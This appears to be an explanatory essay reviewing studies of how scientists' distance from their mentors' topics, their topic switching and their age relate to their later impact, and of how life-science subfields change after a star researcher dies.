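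These regressions explain only about 20 percent of the variation in mentees' impact in chemistry and neuroscience, and about 16 percent in physics. The distance between topics accounts for only part of that, because the regressions also include career length, productivity and the mentor's own citations. Xing and colleagues' curve describes an average over thousands of careers and would be a poor guide to how any particular student will do.

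It also describes only topics, and has little bearing on how closely a protégé should keep to the mentor's standards. This is a serious gap for research judgment, because Zuckerman's laureates said they had mostly learned standards from their mentors.

### The early rewards of staying close

In *Advisor–Advisee Research Overlap and Its Implications for Scientists’ Early-Career Performance*, Ding, Liu and colleagues studied 11,289 American biomedical scientists who trained in the laboratories of 5,632 advisors between 1985 and 2009 and then got faculty positions. They followed each advisee for the first ten years as head of a laboratory. They looked mainly at R01s, the US National Institutes of Health's standard grants for independent projects. Advisees whose research overlapped more with their advisor's were more likely to win an R01, won more R01s, and received more funding. They also published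 more papers, including more highly cited ones, and received more citations.

These results suggest that the common advice to young scientists to set themselves apart from their advisors is at least premature in the first decade. Ding and colleagues considered that an advisee who stays close to the advisor's topics may absorb more of the advisor's tacit knowledge and benefit from the advisor's reputation. They also considered that reviewers may doubt the advisee's ability to work independently, and that advisee and advisor may compete for the same discoveries. Overlap went with better results on every measure of funding and publication, so the advantages probably outweigh the drawbacks on average. Ding and colleagues also report suggestive evidence that competition with the advisor and the need for independence limit the benefit.

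In an earlier version of the study, with 15,271 advisees, Ding and colleagues tested whether the benefit of working on an advisor's topics came from tacit knowledge or from the advisor's reputation. If reputation were the main benefit, advisees should gain most from staying close to a famous advisor's topics. They compared scientists who had trained under the same advisor. They also used the timing of major scientific awards, which can raise an advisor's standing abruptly without changing how the advisor teaches. In both tests, topic overlap helped less as the advisor's status rose.

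That is fairly good evidence against reputation as the explanation, but it supports tacit knowledge only indirectly, because nobody in the study observed the teaching. Famous advisors may have less time to teach, or readers may credit them with protégés' ideas that resemble their own. Either would weaken the benefit of overlap without showing where the benefit comes from. The published version also compares fields of different maturity, which is a sensible check because in a young field less of the craft has presumably been written down and more has to be taught in person. Ding and colleagues conclude from both comparisons that tacit knowledge is the main reason overlap helps.

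Overlap with a mentor's topics showed no link to the citation measure of disruption, so there was no sign that staying close to a mentor made young scientists' early work derivative or that keeping their distance made it more disruptive. But the scores are rough enough that a small effect in either direction could have gone unnoticed.

### How both studies can be right

The studies measure closeness over different periods. Ding and colleagues study the choices advisees make during training, whereas Xing and colleagues average over everything the mentor and protégé published. A woman might begin on her advisor's problems, win her first grant for continuing them, and spend the next 20 years moving away. She would count as close in Ding and colleagues' data and moderately distant in Xing and colleagues' data, and her career would fit both findings.

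The length of the follow-up also matters. In Xing and colleagues' data, new topics contributed the least to mentees' impact early in their careers and took about 20 years to overtake the mentor's primary topics, so a study that stopped after ten years would have missed most of their eventual contribution. Some of that delay is expected, because nobody can collect citations on a topic before publishing on it. But Ma and colleagues found a similar delay among the students of future prizewinners, who lagged behind comparable scientists for about a decade.

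Another possible reason is that one study emphasizes grants and the other citations. A grant panel judges work that hasn't been done yet, and a proposal that continues a good laboratory's research probably looks safer than one that starts from nothing. The panel also consists of established scientists, and if they share the advisor's view of what is worth doing, winning a grant partly measures agreement with that view. Feedback based on such outcomes would tend to keep a learner near its anchor even if better work lay elsewhere.

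In the published version of their study, however, Ding and colleagues found that overlap went with more citations as well, which blurs the contrast between grants and citations. In the earlier version, which included scientists who had trained as far back as 1972, they called the evidence on scientific impact weak. The link between overlap and funding was consistent in both versions, so the case for staying close to a mentor's topics in the early years is firmer for grants than for citations.

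Biomedicine may also differ from physics and chemistry. Setting up a laboratory with animals, cell lines and trained staff is slow and expensive, and a new professor who does this for an unfamiliar problem could easily lose two of her first five years. A theoretical physicist can change problems faster and for less money.

### The scientists who left

Both studies count only people who stayed in science. Ding and colleagues required a faculty position. Xing and colleagues required at least 20 papers and, for their regressions, a career of at least 30 years. They acknowledge that they can't count mentees who tried to become independent early and then left research.

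Those missing mentees could shift the peak of the curve. If many of them moved far from their mentors' topics early, failed and left, the best distance for a beginner would be closer to the mentor than the peak. Liénard and colleagues found that trainees who stayed close were more likely to remain in academia, which gives this some support. But some people also leave because they never develop a research program of their own, and their absence makes staying close look better than it is. The first effect seems more likely to dominate, though the data aren't enough to tell.

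Research on group size shows how leaving out the dropouts can reverse practical advice. Xing, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Academic mentees thrive in big groups, but survive in small groups*, found that mentees from large groups dropped out at higher rates, but those who stayed did better later on. A student who mostly wants to remain in science should therefore probably avoid large groups, however well their surviving members do.

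Researchers have been leaving sooner over time, at least in some fields. RealKM's *Changing demographics of scientific careers* summarizes research by Milojević and colleagues on astronomy, ecology and robotics, which found that the time it took for half of the researchers to leave their field fell from 35 years in the 1960s to 5 years in the 2010s. If people left at a constant rate, about 55 percent of the 1960s group would still be active after 30 years, compared with fewer than 2 percent of the 2010s group. The second percentage is too low, because people with permanent jobs tend to stay. Still, a study of 30-year careers that began before 1990 describes people who worked under much easier conditions than current students, and it may overstate how long a newcomer can wait for an independent line of research to produce results.

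A young scientist can lose her job after a few bad years, which gives her a reason to stay close to her mentor's topics that an AI system doesn't have.

### Short steps and long jumps

Evidence on how scientists change direction supports moving away from a mentor's topics in short steps. It less clearly supports waiting until later in a career to take them.

In *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured how far a scientist's new paper pivots by comparing the mix of journals it cites with the mix cited in her earlier papers. Papers that depart sharply from an author's earlier work tend to receive fewer citations, a pattern they call the pivot penalty. They found it across fields, career stages, levels of productivity and funding situations, and also in research during the COVID-19 pandemic.

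The penalty applies to single papers, and its effect on a whole career is uncertain. A scientist's first paper in an unfamiliar field is often a learning exercise, and the tenth may be much better. Scientists who make large pivots may also differ from those who don't. Some may have switched because their old work had stopped producing results, in which case another paper on the old subject might have done even worse than a poorly cited one on the new subject. Staying with a topic can also hurt scientists when their whole field changes, as it did many machine learning researchers when deep learning arrived.

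Hill and colleagues measure distance from a scientist's own recent work, while Xing and colleagues measure distance from the mentor. A neuroscientist who takes one short step every two years could be very far from her supervisor after 30 years without ever making a large pivot. The pivot penalty is therefore a reason to keep each step short, but not a reason to keep the total distance small. The falling side of the inverted U is a reason to limit the total distance, but a weaker one, because the evidence comes from scientists who chose their own paths and stayed in science.

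The same distinction applies to AI training. A penalty for drifting from a fixed reference model, like the one Tong and colleagues used, limits total distance, so it discourages a long series of small, well-supported changes as much as a single jump to the same place. If developers periodically replaced the reference model with the current one, the penalty would limit the size of each step but not the total distance.

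In *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, Zeng, Shen and colleagues (2019) studied when physicists change topics during their careers. Their sample was 3,420 physicists who had each published at least 50 papers in the journals of the American Physical Society. They grouped each physicist's papers into topics by shared references, and found that most physicists had only three or four substantial topics. The chance that a physicist would switch topics from one paper to the next rose until about the twentieth year of the career. The most productive tenth switched less than average in roughly the first 12 years and more than average after that. Zeng and colleagues conclude that frequent early switching may be bad for a career, and suggest that funders give young scientists more follow-up grants for topics they have already studied.

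This pattern is consistent with staying close at first and exploring later, but it could have other explanations. As Zeng and colleagues point out, young scientists may switch because they couldn't make progress on a topic, in which case the switching is a result of low productivity. The later pattern may largely reflect seniority. *Search strategies along the academic lifecycle* describes how a supervisor may assign a student's first problem, while a professor oversees students working on a range of problems. A professor with ten students will publish a lot, and her consecutive papers will often be on different topics, even if she hasn't explored anything new for years. Zeng and colleagues' measure counts going back and forth between two old topics as switching. If supervisors assign the early problems, the lack of switching among young physicists is weak evidence about their own judgment.

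Zeng and colleagues also found that the physicists with the most citations per paper switched topics less than average at every stage of their careers. This appears to be an argument against ever changing topics, and it does not fit a gradual move to independence.

Yang, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative adventurers have more future academic impact*, found a likely explanation: success seems to make scientists stay in their areas, which makes staying look like a cause of success. In their main data, 25,245 physicists with at least ten papers each, frequent switchers also had fewer citations. But scientists whose past papers had done well were less likely to change areas for the next one. Among physicists with similar early success, the link between switching in the first ten years and later citations almost disappeared. In a regression that also adjusted for the number of early papers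 and for when and in which area a scientist began, those who switched more did slightly better later.

Yang and colleagues then measured separately how often a scientist enters an area absent from her last five papers and how far her papers lie from those before them. Going from statistics to machine learning is a short move, while going from acoustics to lasers is a long one. Frequent moves went with more citations later, and long moves with fewer. About 14 percent of the physicists were in the upper half for frequency and the lower half for distance. These "conservative adventurers", as Yang and colleagues call them, had the best later results. Four years into their careers, they could expect about 19 percent more citations per future paper (plausible range 13 to 25 percent) than similar scientists who moved rarely but far, the least successful group. This was the largest gap at any career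 point the researchers tried. Against everyone else combined, the advantage was about 10 percent. The general pattern also held in biomedicine and chemistry.

Most scientists who change direction also seem to make short moves. RPI's *Analysis shows that scientists change their research interest in patterns* (2017) summarizes research in which few scientists left their original focus. Those who did moved gradually and usually carried favorite topics from earlier in their careers into the new work. Likewise, to match the real data, the simulated scientist in Zeng and colleagues' career model has to build on one of her own earlier papers about 60 percent of the time and move beyond the closest neighboring subjects only about 20 percent of the time.

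Conservative adventurers already had an advantage a few years into their careers, so Zeng and colleagues' advice to keep young scientists on their current topics may be stricter than necessary. A beginner could probably start moving early if each new problem is close enough to the last that most of what she has learned remains useful. It is harder to establish whether scientists can benefit from adopting this pattern on purpose. Yang and colleagues found that scientists who switched abruptly to frequent, short moves wrote significantly more successful papers afterward, and they argue that such an abrupt switch was probably deliberate. But a scientist might also change her habits because she has just moved to a better department or found a good collaborator, which could explain some of the improvement.

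## Whether older scientists resist new ideas

Planck was complaining about how established scientists respond when somebody else's idea contradicts their work, whereas studies of topic choice follow scientists as they pick their own next problem. If experience makes scientists harder to convince, their anchors strengthen as they age, and a panel of senior experts may pass on views the evidence no longer supports. Historians and sociologists have looked for this effect of age in old controversies by finding out who accepted a theory and when. More recently, other researchers have looked for it in the citations of millions of papers. The two approaches seem to give conflicting results, mainly because they measure different things.

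### How Darwin's contemporaries came round

In *Planck's Principle* (1978), David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested Darwin's prediction that experienced naturalists would not accept his theory. They took British scientists who were active when the *Origin of Species* appeared in 1859, and used their written opinions from the next decade to work out when each accepted that species evolve. According to the science blog Nintil, 50 of the 67 scientists in the sample had accepted evolution after ten years. The study followed the same people throughout, so newcomers replacing the dead can't account for any of this change.

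The accepters averaged 39.6 years old and the holdouts 48.1, which gives Planck some support. But ages varied so much within each group that age explained less than 10 percent of the variation in who accepted the theory. If the ages in each group follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen accepter would be older than a randomly chosen holdout roughly three times in ten. The holdouts' average also comes from only 17 people, so a few very old men could have raised it by several years.

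Among the scientists who accepted evolution, the older ones took no longer than the younger ones. An article in Hektoen International, a medical humanities journal, reports a sample of 78 scientists and concludes that age had no influence. That conclusion goes too far, since the few scientists who never accepted evolution were somewhat older on average.

Many of Darwin's contemporaries came to believe that species change but still doubted that natural selection was the main cause. A scientist could therefore count as a convert while rejecting Darwin's most original idea, and older scientists may have done this more often.

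### Older scientists among the first converts

In some controversies, older scientists were among the first to change sides. In the 1770s, Antoine Lavoisier began to replace the theory that burning materials release a substance called phlogiston with the theory that they combine with oxygen. H. Gilman McCann examined scientific papers from 1760 to 1795 and found that younger authors were more likely to use the oxygen theory, but only after 1785, when chemists were already adopting it in large numbers. The first converts, between 1772 and 1777, were middle-aged men with close ties to Lavoisier. McCann also argued that the rising average age of British scientists slowed the theory's acceptance among British scientists of all ages, which is closer to older scientists obstructing a theory than to resisting it themselves.

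Peter Messeri found a similar sequence in geology. In *Age Differences in the Reception of New Scientific Theories* (1988), he followed 96 North American earth scientists through the 1960s and early 1970s, while most geologists were giving up the belief that continents stay in place and adopting plate tectonics, the theory that the earth's crust consists of large, slowly moving plates. Messeri used each scientist's publications to find the year they began working on the assumption that continents move. Those who had done so by 1963 were on average 19 years further into their careers than those who had not. The gap was 23 years for 1964. It began to narrow in 1966, when discoveries about the sea floor and earthquakes were convincing many geologists, and later reversed.

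Messeri's explanation is that adopting a theory can damage a scientist's career while most of the field considers it disreputable, and senior scientists can take that risk more safely. Once the theory is respectable, the risk disappears, and young scientists adopt it faster because they have less invested in the old one. Few geologists converted before 1966, so the early averages are imprecise, but the gap is probably too large to be due to chance. If Messeri is right, publications are a poor guide to what young scientists believe. A young geologist who privately accepted continental drift in 1963 but waited until 1967 to write about it would look like a slow convert.

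Age didn't separate the two sides in Planck's own quarrel over heat either. Messeri points out that Planck's opponent Ostwald was only five years older than he was, while Boltzmann, whose work helped Planck's side, was fourteen years older. In *Age and the Acceptance of Cliometrics* (1980), Diamond studied how economic historians took up statistical methods and economic theory, and he also found that age had only a weak effect.

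The largest comparison, a chapter of the *Handbook of Genius* that Nintil summarizes, finds a clear effect of age. It pools 28 controversies between 1543 and the 1960s, involving almost 4,000 scientists. Those younger than average were 1.6 times as likely to support the new idea, and the average ages of supporters and opponents differed by 14.6 years. But the effect varied so much between disputes that the average is little help in predicting the next one. The correlation between age and acceptance was −0.50 for Freud's psychoanalysis, which means that younger people were much more likely to favor it. In a nineteenth-century dispute over whether life can arise from nonliving matter, the correlation was 0.09, too small to distinguish from zero in a group of 43.

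### Theories that lost

Most of these theories were eventually accepted, and leaving out the ones that failed can badly distort the comparison. Suppose 20 new theories appear and only two are right. One group of scientists accepts all 20. Another accepts one of the two right theories and rejects the other 19. A historian who studies only the two right theories will conclude that the first group was twice as good at recognizing the truth, even though it was wrong about 18 theories and the second group was wrong about only one.

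Some of the resistance historians find among older scientists may therefore have been good judgment. Psychoanalysis had the strongest age effect in the pooled study, and much of Freud's theory has since lost its scientific standing. Geologists who rejected Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift in the 1920s also had good reason, since he had no workable explanation of what moved the continents.

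Studying only theories that were eventually accepted can also hide the harm that resistance does. If senior scientists ever permanently suppressed a good theory, it would not appear on a list of successful revolutions.

Diamond (1988) studied polywater, a supposed new form of water that excited chemists in the late 1960s until they traced its strange properties to contamination. According to Nintil, young scientists were no more likely than older ones to believe in it. This is only one case, but if young scientists were generally more willing to accept new ideas, they should have been more likely to believe in it. Together with the small effects for evolution and cliometrics, this result suggests that age is a poor guide to whether a scientist will accept a particular theory.

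### Novelty rises while disruption falls

Citation data avoid the problem of picking famous controversies because they also cover ordinary research. In *Aging and the Narrowing of Scientific Innovation*, Cui, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyzed 12.5 million scientists who each published at least three papers between 1960 and 2020. They measured a scientist's age by years since their first paper. As scientists aged, their papers became more novel and less disruptive.

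A paper counts as novel in their data if it draws on areas of research that other papers rarely connect. Coauthor Lingfei Wu told Pittwire, the University of Pittsburgh's news site, that older scientists recombine ideas more because they know more.

To measure disruption, Cui and colleagues look at the later papers that cite a given paper, the earlier papers on its reference list, or both:

D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

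Here a is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite only the references. The score runs from −1 to 1. Suppose 30 later papers cite a chemist's paper but none of its references, 10 cite both, and 60 cite only the references. The score is (30 − 10) / 100, or 0.2.

Among 64,385 scientists with careers of at least 40 years, the chance of producing a paper in the most disruptive 10 percent fell sharply with career age in every field. Departures from academia can't explain the decline within this group, because everyone in it stayed. This helps answer an objection from Park Jonghwa, a biomedical engineer quoted in Asia Business Daily's *Why Do Older Scientists Become More Conservative?*, that disruptive scientists may leave academia earlier.

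Studying only scientists with long careers creates a different problem. If a scientist needs an unusually successful early paper to stay in science for 40 years, the early work of those who stay will look better than their typical work, and their later papers will look worse by comparison. Departures can also hide a decline, because once weaker scientists have left, the older ones who remain may do as well as the young on average even if each of them has declined. Gerald Marschke, who coauthored a 2022 study of attrition, told SciTechDaily that older scientists have "stood the test of time" but are on average past their best.

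The decline also varies between scientists. *The Longevity of Innovation* (2026), a study of 87,419 scientists with careers of at least 40 years, found that disruption fell with age among both generalists, who explore many fields, and specialists. But generalists late in their careers were about as likely to write a highly disruptive paper as specialists at the start of theirs. The generalists also published less. *Quantifying the dynamics of peak innovation in scientific careers* (2023) found that scientists tended to reach their peak, meaning their most disruptive paper, earlier than they would have if their papers had come in random order, but that later peaks tended to be higher. The study's models explained less than 9 percent of the variation in physicists' peaks, so these patterns would help little in judging an individual scientist.

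### Older references and more criticism

Cui and colleagues also found a "nostalgia effect," in which scientists cite older work as their careers go on. Pittwire reports that the average age of the papers a scientist cites rises by about one month for each year of their career. The paper a scientist cites most often over a career typically appeared two years before their own first publication.

An increase of one month a year in the average age of a scientist's references is small. If a scientist stopped reading and kept citing the same papers, the average would rise by twelve months a year, or 40 years after 40 years. In medicine, it rises from 7.9 years to only 10.1, according to Dagens PS's *Studie*. Even veteran researchers are therefore replacing most of what they cite. In an interview with Steimer (2026), in *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*, James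 Evans, a sociologist and coauthor of the study, claims that older scientists are "largely immune to new ideas and actively fight against them." "Largely immune" is hard to reconcile with references that age so slowly.

*Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance* (Cui, Wu and Evans, 2022), an earlier version of the research, compared scientists whose most cited paper came in their first five years with those who waited more than 20 years for theirs. References aged faster among the early successes. They aged less among scientists who moved to new institutions, took up new topics or worked with younger coauthors. One explanation is that success strengthens a scientist's anchor and new surroundings weaken it. But scientists who keep up with new work may also be more likely to choose to move.

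There is better evidence that leaders influence what their teams cite. According to ERR Novaator's *Analüüs*, Cui and colleagues compared more than 190,000 teams, looking at cases where the corresponding author, usually the team's leader, changed between papers. Teams cited newer work under a younger leader. This is more persuasive than comparing unrelated scientists, although a new leader may also bring a new topic. Cui and colleagues also compared preprints with their published versions and concluded that older reviewers push authors toward older papers.

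Packalen and Bhattacharya (2015), in *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas*, measured the use of new ideas without relying on citations, by searching the text of nearly all biomedical articles since 1946 for words and phrases that had recently entered the field. According to Nintil, researchers just starting out built on new ideas about 22 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for those 40 years into their careers. Teams with a young first author and an experienced last author were the most likely to use new ideas, more so than teams of young researchers alone. A beginner may notice more new ideas, and a senior colleague can tell which ones the laboratory could use.

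To measure opposition to new work, Cui and colleagues collected about 236 million sentences citing other research. An annotator labeled 20,000 of them by hand, and a second person checked samples. A citation counted as critical if it challenged or questioned the cited work, or explicitly expressed a different view. According to Hindustan Times' *Why science is becoming less innovative*, older researchers were more likely to criticize newer papers, often citing older work as evidence, while other researchers were less likely to criticize older researchers' papers.

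Two senior scientists reviewed 100 of the labels and judged 89 percent correct, but the labels are less reliable than that figure suggests. If only one citation in 20 is critical, someone who labeled every sentence uncritical would be right 95 percent of the time. The 2022 version used a broader definition of a critical citation, which included sentences that only compared or contrasted two papers. It found that the share of papers with at least one critical citation rose by about 15 percent over 30 years of a career.

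An even bigger problem is that a count of criticisms can't show whether they were justified. Most new papers have real faults, and experienced scientists are better placed to see them. The fact that older scientists receive less criticism is more worrying, because younger ones may be holding back out of deference. Studying what happens to a field after a star scientist dies tests for that deference more directly.

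### The end of mandatory retirement

Until 1994, American universities could require professors to retire at 70, while British academics had to retire at 65 until 2011. Cui and colleagues used this difference to test whether keeping older scientists in their jobs leads a country's researchers to cite older work. After 1994, the references in American papers became older relative to those in British papers, which Cui and colleagues attributed to the end of mandatory retirement in the United States.

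The evidence for this conclusion is much weaker than the evidence on individual careers. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, note that the difference is statistically significant only in 1998 and 1999, when it is about 0.3 years. They extended the comparison and found that references were getting older in both countries well before 1994. In Cui and colleagues' own data, the small gap between the countries starts around 1989. In Web of Science, another database, the references in American papers from 1995 to 2024 averaged 10 years old, and those in British papers averaged 9.9.

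The size of the effect is also hard to believe. If references age by a month for each year of a career, a rise of 0.3 years, or nearly four months, would require the average American scientist's career length to increase by almost four years relative to the average British scientist's. Almost nobody could have joined or left American science in the four years after the rule ended for that to happen by 1998. Nintil cites demographic research attributing only 8 percent of the rise in American scientists' average age to falling retirement rates after 1993. Senior scientists may also have led younger colleagues to cite older papers, but that influence would have to be very strong to explain the rest of the effect.

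### What the disruption index picks up

Larrègue and Gingras mainly criticize the disruption index for measuring how people cite, which may have little to do with whether one idea replaced another. A paper scores 0.33 if two later papers cite it but not its references and a third cites both, although nobody would call a paper with three citations a scientific revolution.

Larrègue and Gingras also re-examined the country data from Cui and colleagues, who had contrasted young scientific workforces in China and India with older ones in the United States and Britain. By the same measure, however, the most disruptive countries are Iraq, where 57.5 percent of papers have a positive score, and Nigeria, with 56 percent. China has 26.9 percent, although its scientists have almost the same average career age as those in Iraq and Nigeria. Larrègue and Gingras suggest that the index may reflect the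 habits of small or poorly funded research systems, or the replacement of international references with local ones.

This is strong evidence against using the index to compare countries. It is weaker evidence against the decline within careers, since most scientists don't move from a country like Iraq to one like the United States mid-career. But as scientists age, they become more likely to publish in a long-running line of research, where later authors habitually cite several of its papers together. This lowers the newest paper's score even if it is the only one those authors needed. Other critics have found that the index doesn't match researchers' own assessments of which of their papers broke new ground.

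Supporters of the index have some answers. Steimer reports that Cui and colleagues checked their results against the text of papers, peer reviews and natural experiments. The findings on reference age and critical citations don't depend on the index, although they don't show that older scientists produce fewer breakthroughs. Russell Funk, who helped devise the index, told STAT News that aging is one of the top reasons science has become less disruptive.

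Evans himself gives a more useful response with Hongbo Fang in *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025). They argue that the index mixes two kinds of contribution. Some papers become a foundation that a field builds on, and later authors cite them alongside the work that followed. Others supply a tool, a dataset or a review that people in many fields use without citing anything related. For example, someone who uses a program for analyzing microscope images will cite it but not the papers its programmers relied on. About 74 percent of the citations that count as disruptive are isolated in this way, so useful software can score as disruptive without having overturned a theory.

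Fang and Evans separated the two and found that older scientists' papers were much less likely to serve as general tools but slightly more likely to serve as foundations. The foundation measure was also better than the disruption index at identifying papers that won Nobel Prizes or introduced new concepts. It still relies on citations, and its link with age is weak, so the finding doesn't show that scientists get better at founding fields. But it casts serious doubt on the claim that they get worse, and one of the people who made that claim helped produce the evidence.

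In a study published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in October 2026, researchers followed about 206,000 scientists with careers of more than 40 years, according to Wang's *资深科学家的颠覆性成果“更长久”* ("Senior scientists' disruptive results 'last longer'") (2026). The chance of writing a highly disruptive paper fell with experience, as in other studies. But the chance of writing a persistently disruptive paper, one that displaced earlier work and was not displaced itself, rose from about 1 percent early in a career to about 2.2 percent after 40 years. Physics World's *Experienced scientists produce more persistently disruptive research, finds study* (2026) presents this as a challenge to the idea that scientists become less innovative with age.

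That reading may be too generous. Senior scientists attract more citations, press coverage and funding, which could keep their papers in circulation. Balazs Aczel, a psychologist who commented on the study, notes that a young researcher with a disruptive idea may invite a senior one to sign the paper for strategic reasons. The older scientist then gets credit for the younger one's judgment. The same problem affects nearly every study of age and innovation that relies on multi-author papers.

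### Accepting an idea and displacing one

Hull and colleagues studied what scientists thought of someone else's theory as evidence for it accumulated. The disruption studies look at whether a scientist's own papers made earlier ones unnecessary, which is much rarer than accepting a new theory. A geologist who had mapped the Alps for 25 years could have accepted plate tectonics in 1967 after an afternoon with the new data, then mapped the Alps for another 20 years with a better explanation of how they formed. She would count as a quick convert, but her references would grow older and few of her papers would make earlier work unnecessary.

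She could have done this without being stubborn. She would have lost little by changing her mind, but starting on a new problem would have meant giving up much of what she was good at. Given the pivot penalty, staying may have been the sensible choice. Nintil similarly doubts that older scientists are especially slow to accept that a central belief in their field is wrong, and suggests they are more likely to overlook a method from elsewhere that would improve their own work.

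Some of the historical studies measured more than belief. McCann and Messeri defined converts as scientists who used the new theory in their own research, which takes more commitment than agreeing with it.

An expert who rates research projects also has to judge ideas before the decisive evidence arrives, whereas most of Darwin's converts and most geologists could wait for it. The closest parallel is the handful of geologists who were already working with the idea of moving continents in 1963. They were much older than their colleagues, which is the opposite of what Planck's principle would predict, though their secure jobs may explain this better than their judgment does.

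## What happens to a field when a star scientist dies

Studies of when scientists changed their minds leave out anyone who stayed away from a field because of the eminent person leading it. To look for such people, Azoulay and colleagues studied the fields of 452 star life scientists who died while still doing research. After a star's death, former collaborators published less in the field than expected, while scientists who had never worked with the star published more. The additional papers were unusually likely to become highly cited.

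### Fields that lost a star and fields that kept one

The 452 stars died between 1975 and 2003, half of them by the age of 61. All had published papers or held grants shortly before they died. About 41 percent died suddenly, and most of the others after a long illness. On average, each had published 138 papers and received $16.6 million from the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

Azoulay and colleagues used the text of papers to decide where a field begins and ends. They couldn't use collaborations or citations, because those were what they wanted to study. They began with every paper from the star's last five years that listed the star as last author, since the last author in the life sciences is normally the head of the laboratory. For each paper, a tool in PubMed, the US government's index of biomedical research, found others with similar titles, abstracts and subject keywords. Each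 resulting set counted as one subfield. Ira Herskowitz, a yeast biologist who died in 2003, had 12 such papers. One was about how yeast forms spores, and the tool found 72 papers related to it.

The stars had 3,076 subfields. These are very small areas of research, averaging 76 papers each at the time of the star's death. Half of the pairs of subfields belonging to the same star share no papers.

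The researchers then found 31,142 comparison subfields around stars who were still alive. They looked for papers published in the same journal and year as the dead star's paper, with similar numbers of authors and citations, and whose last author was a living star of about the same age. One match for Herskowitz's yeast paper was a hepatitis C paper from the biophysicist Alan Perelson. The subjects don't need to be related, because the comparison only has to show how activity around a prominent paper of that age normally rises and fades.

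Suppose non-collaborators publish 10 papers a year in a subfield before its star dies and 8 a year afterward. If their output in the comparison subfields falls from 10 papers a year to 7 over the same period, we would have expected it to fall to 7 in the star's subfield too. The 8 papers are therefore about 14 percent more than expected, even though output fell. Economists call this method difference-in-differences because it compares the change in one group with the change in another. Azoulay and colleagues used a statistical model that makes the same comparison while adjusting for the calendar year and the age of each subfield.

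The example resembles the real data, in which activity in both groups peaked about two years before the death and then fell. When Azoulay and colleagues report that non-collaborators published more after a star died, they mean more than expected from the comparison subfields, not necessarily more than before the death.

The method works only if both groups would have developed the same way had the star lived. Nobody can check this directly, but it is plausible because the two groups followed similar paths before the deaths. Sudden deaths provide the cleanest evidence, since a star who knows he is dying could prepare a successor. The main results held for both sudden and expected deaths.

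### Collaborators publish less and others publish more

Collaborators' papers in the subfield fell by about 21 percent relative to the comparison subfields (plausible range 11 to 29 percent), and non-collaborators' papers rose by 8.6 percent (2.5 to 15 percent). Both effects grew over time, and within five years the additional papers fully offset the decline. NIH grants followed a similar pattern.

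Collaborators' output fell by 21 percent and everyone else's rose by 8.6 percent, but collaborators had written only about 11 percent of the papers. In a subfield with 100 papers, that means a loss of about two papers and a gain of nearly eight. The net gain of a little over 5 percent agrees with Azoulay and colleagues' estimate of 5.2 percent for all authors together, though that estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from no change. Undark's *Do the Deaths of Top Scientists Make Way for New Growth?* (2019) presents the results as reassuring because the fields kept evolving and didn't collapse. That seems fair, but the researchers excluded the star's own papers from every count. With those included, a subfield may well have published no more than it would have if the star had lived.

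An earlier study, *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008), followed 5,267 medical school faculty members who had coauthored papers with one of 112 stars who died suddenly. Their output, counting papers in frequently cited journals more heavily, fell by about 8 percent compared with that of similar scientists whose star coauthor was still alive. The decline took three or four years to become clear and did not reverse, so grief is unlikely to be the main cause.

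Collaborators whose topics were closest to the star's lost the most. The regression results imply that their output fell by about 17 percent, against 6 or 7 percent for the other collaborators. The loss of a skilled co-worker doesn't seem to be the main explanation, because people who had worked with the star most often or most recently didn't suffer much more than the others. The study also found no sign that the damage was greater when the star had sat on NIH grant panels or when the collaborator was a former trainee, as would be expected if collaborators had lost a patron. There is weaker evidence that losing a highly cited star did more damage. How well funded the star was made little difference to the damage.

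The result for former trainees helps test whether protégés of eminent mentors succeed because of sponsorship. If a mentor's influence sustains a student's career, the student should do worse after the mentor dies. But the estimate is imprecise and covers only papers, and a mentor's support probably matters less for papers than for prizes.

Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the collaborators had lost a source of ideas. If that is right, the stars had good judgment, at least about topics close to their own. So the newcomers' success after a star's death can't simply mean that the star had been leading everyone in the wrong direction.

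### Newcomers with ideas from elsewhere

Azoulay and colleagues ranked the additional papers by citations against all biomedical papers from the same year to judge their quality.

| Citation rank of the paper | Change in non-collaborators' papers after the star's death |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
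| Top 1 percent | +38% |

The changes in the first three rows could easily be due to chance, so nearly all the growth came from papers in the top quarter. Papers in the top 1 percent are rare, so even a 38 percent increase adds few of them to any one subfield.

Part of the jump in newcomers' citations may be citations the star would otherwise have received. Had Herskowitz lived, his laboratory might have made the next important discovery about yeast spores, and later authors would have cited him for it. If someone else makes the same discovery a year later, that paper appears in the table as a highly cited contribution by a non-collaborator, although the field is no further ahead than if he had lived. This can't easily explain why the newcomers drew on different literature.

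Most of the growth came from scientists who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, rather than from the star's established competitors. Most of these newcomers already had careers in other areas, and only about 1 percent of all the papers came from people publishing for the first time. Planck, by contrast, expected a new generation to grow up with the new idea.

The newcomers worked on the subfield's central questions but relied on research from outside it. The number of papers that cited none of the subfield's earlier work rose by about 14 percent, while the number that cited some of it did not rise. Papers that did not cite the star's work increased by 16 percent, compared with 8 percent for papers that did. The growth was also concentrated in papers with more recent references.

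The newcomers' success may be consistent with the pivot penalty, the tendency of papers far from an author's earlier work to receive fewer citations. These subfields are so small that a scientist can count as a newcomer after a fairly short move. The researchers checked for experience in any of the star's subfields, and their conclusions held. Even so, someone who had studied spores in a different fungus might count as an outsider while already knowing most of the necessary methods. The table also counts only successes and failures within the subfield, so it doesn't show whether the newcomers would have earned more citations by staying where they were.

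The new papers did not radically displace earlier work, according to the disruption measure. In MIT News' *New science blooms after star researchers die, study finds*, Azoulay says the study is about everyday "normal science," Kuhn's term for research within an accepted framework. The study therefore can't show whether a star's death would help a theory that contradicts the framework, as Boltzmann's account of entropy contradicted Planck's.

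### Why outsiders stay away

In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 stars sat on NIH grant panels and another three were journal editors, positions they could have used to keep others out of their fields. Leaving these six out hardly changes the results. This is good evidence against formal gatekeeping by the stars themselves, but weaker evidence against informal gatekeeping, since an eminent scientist can also review manuscripts, write letters about job candidates or advise editors privately.

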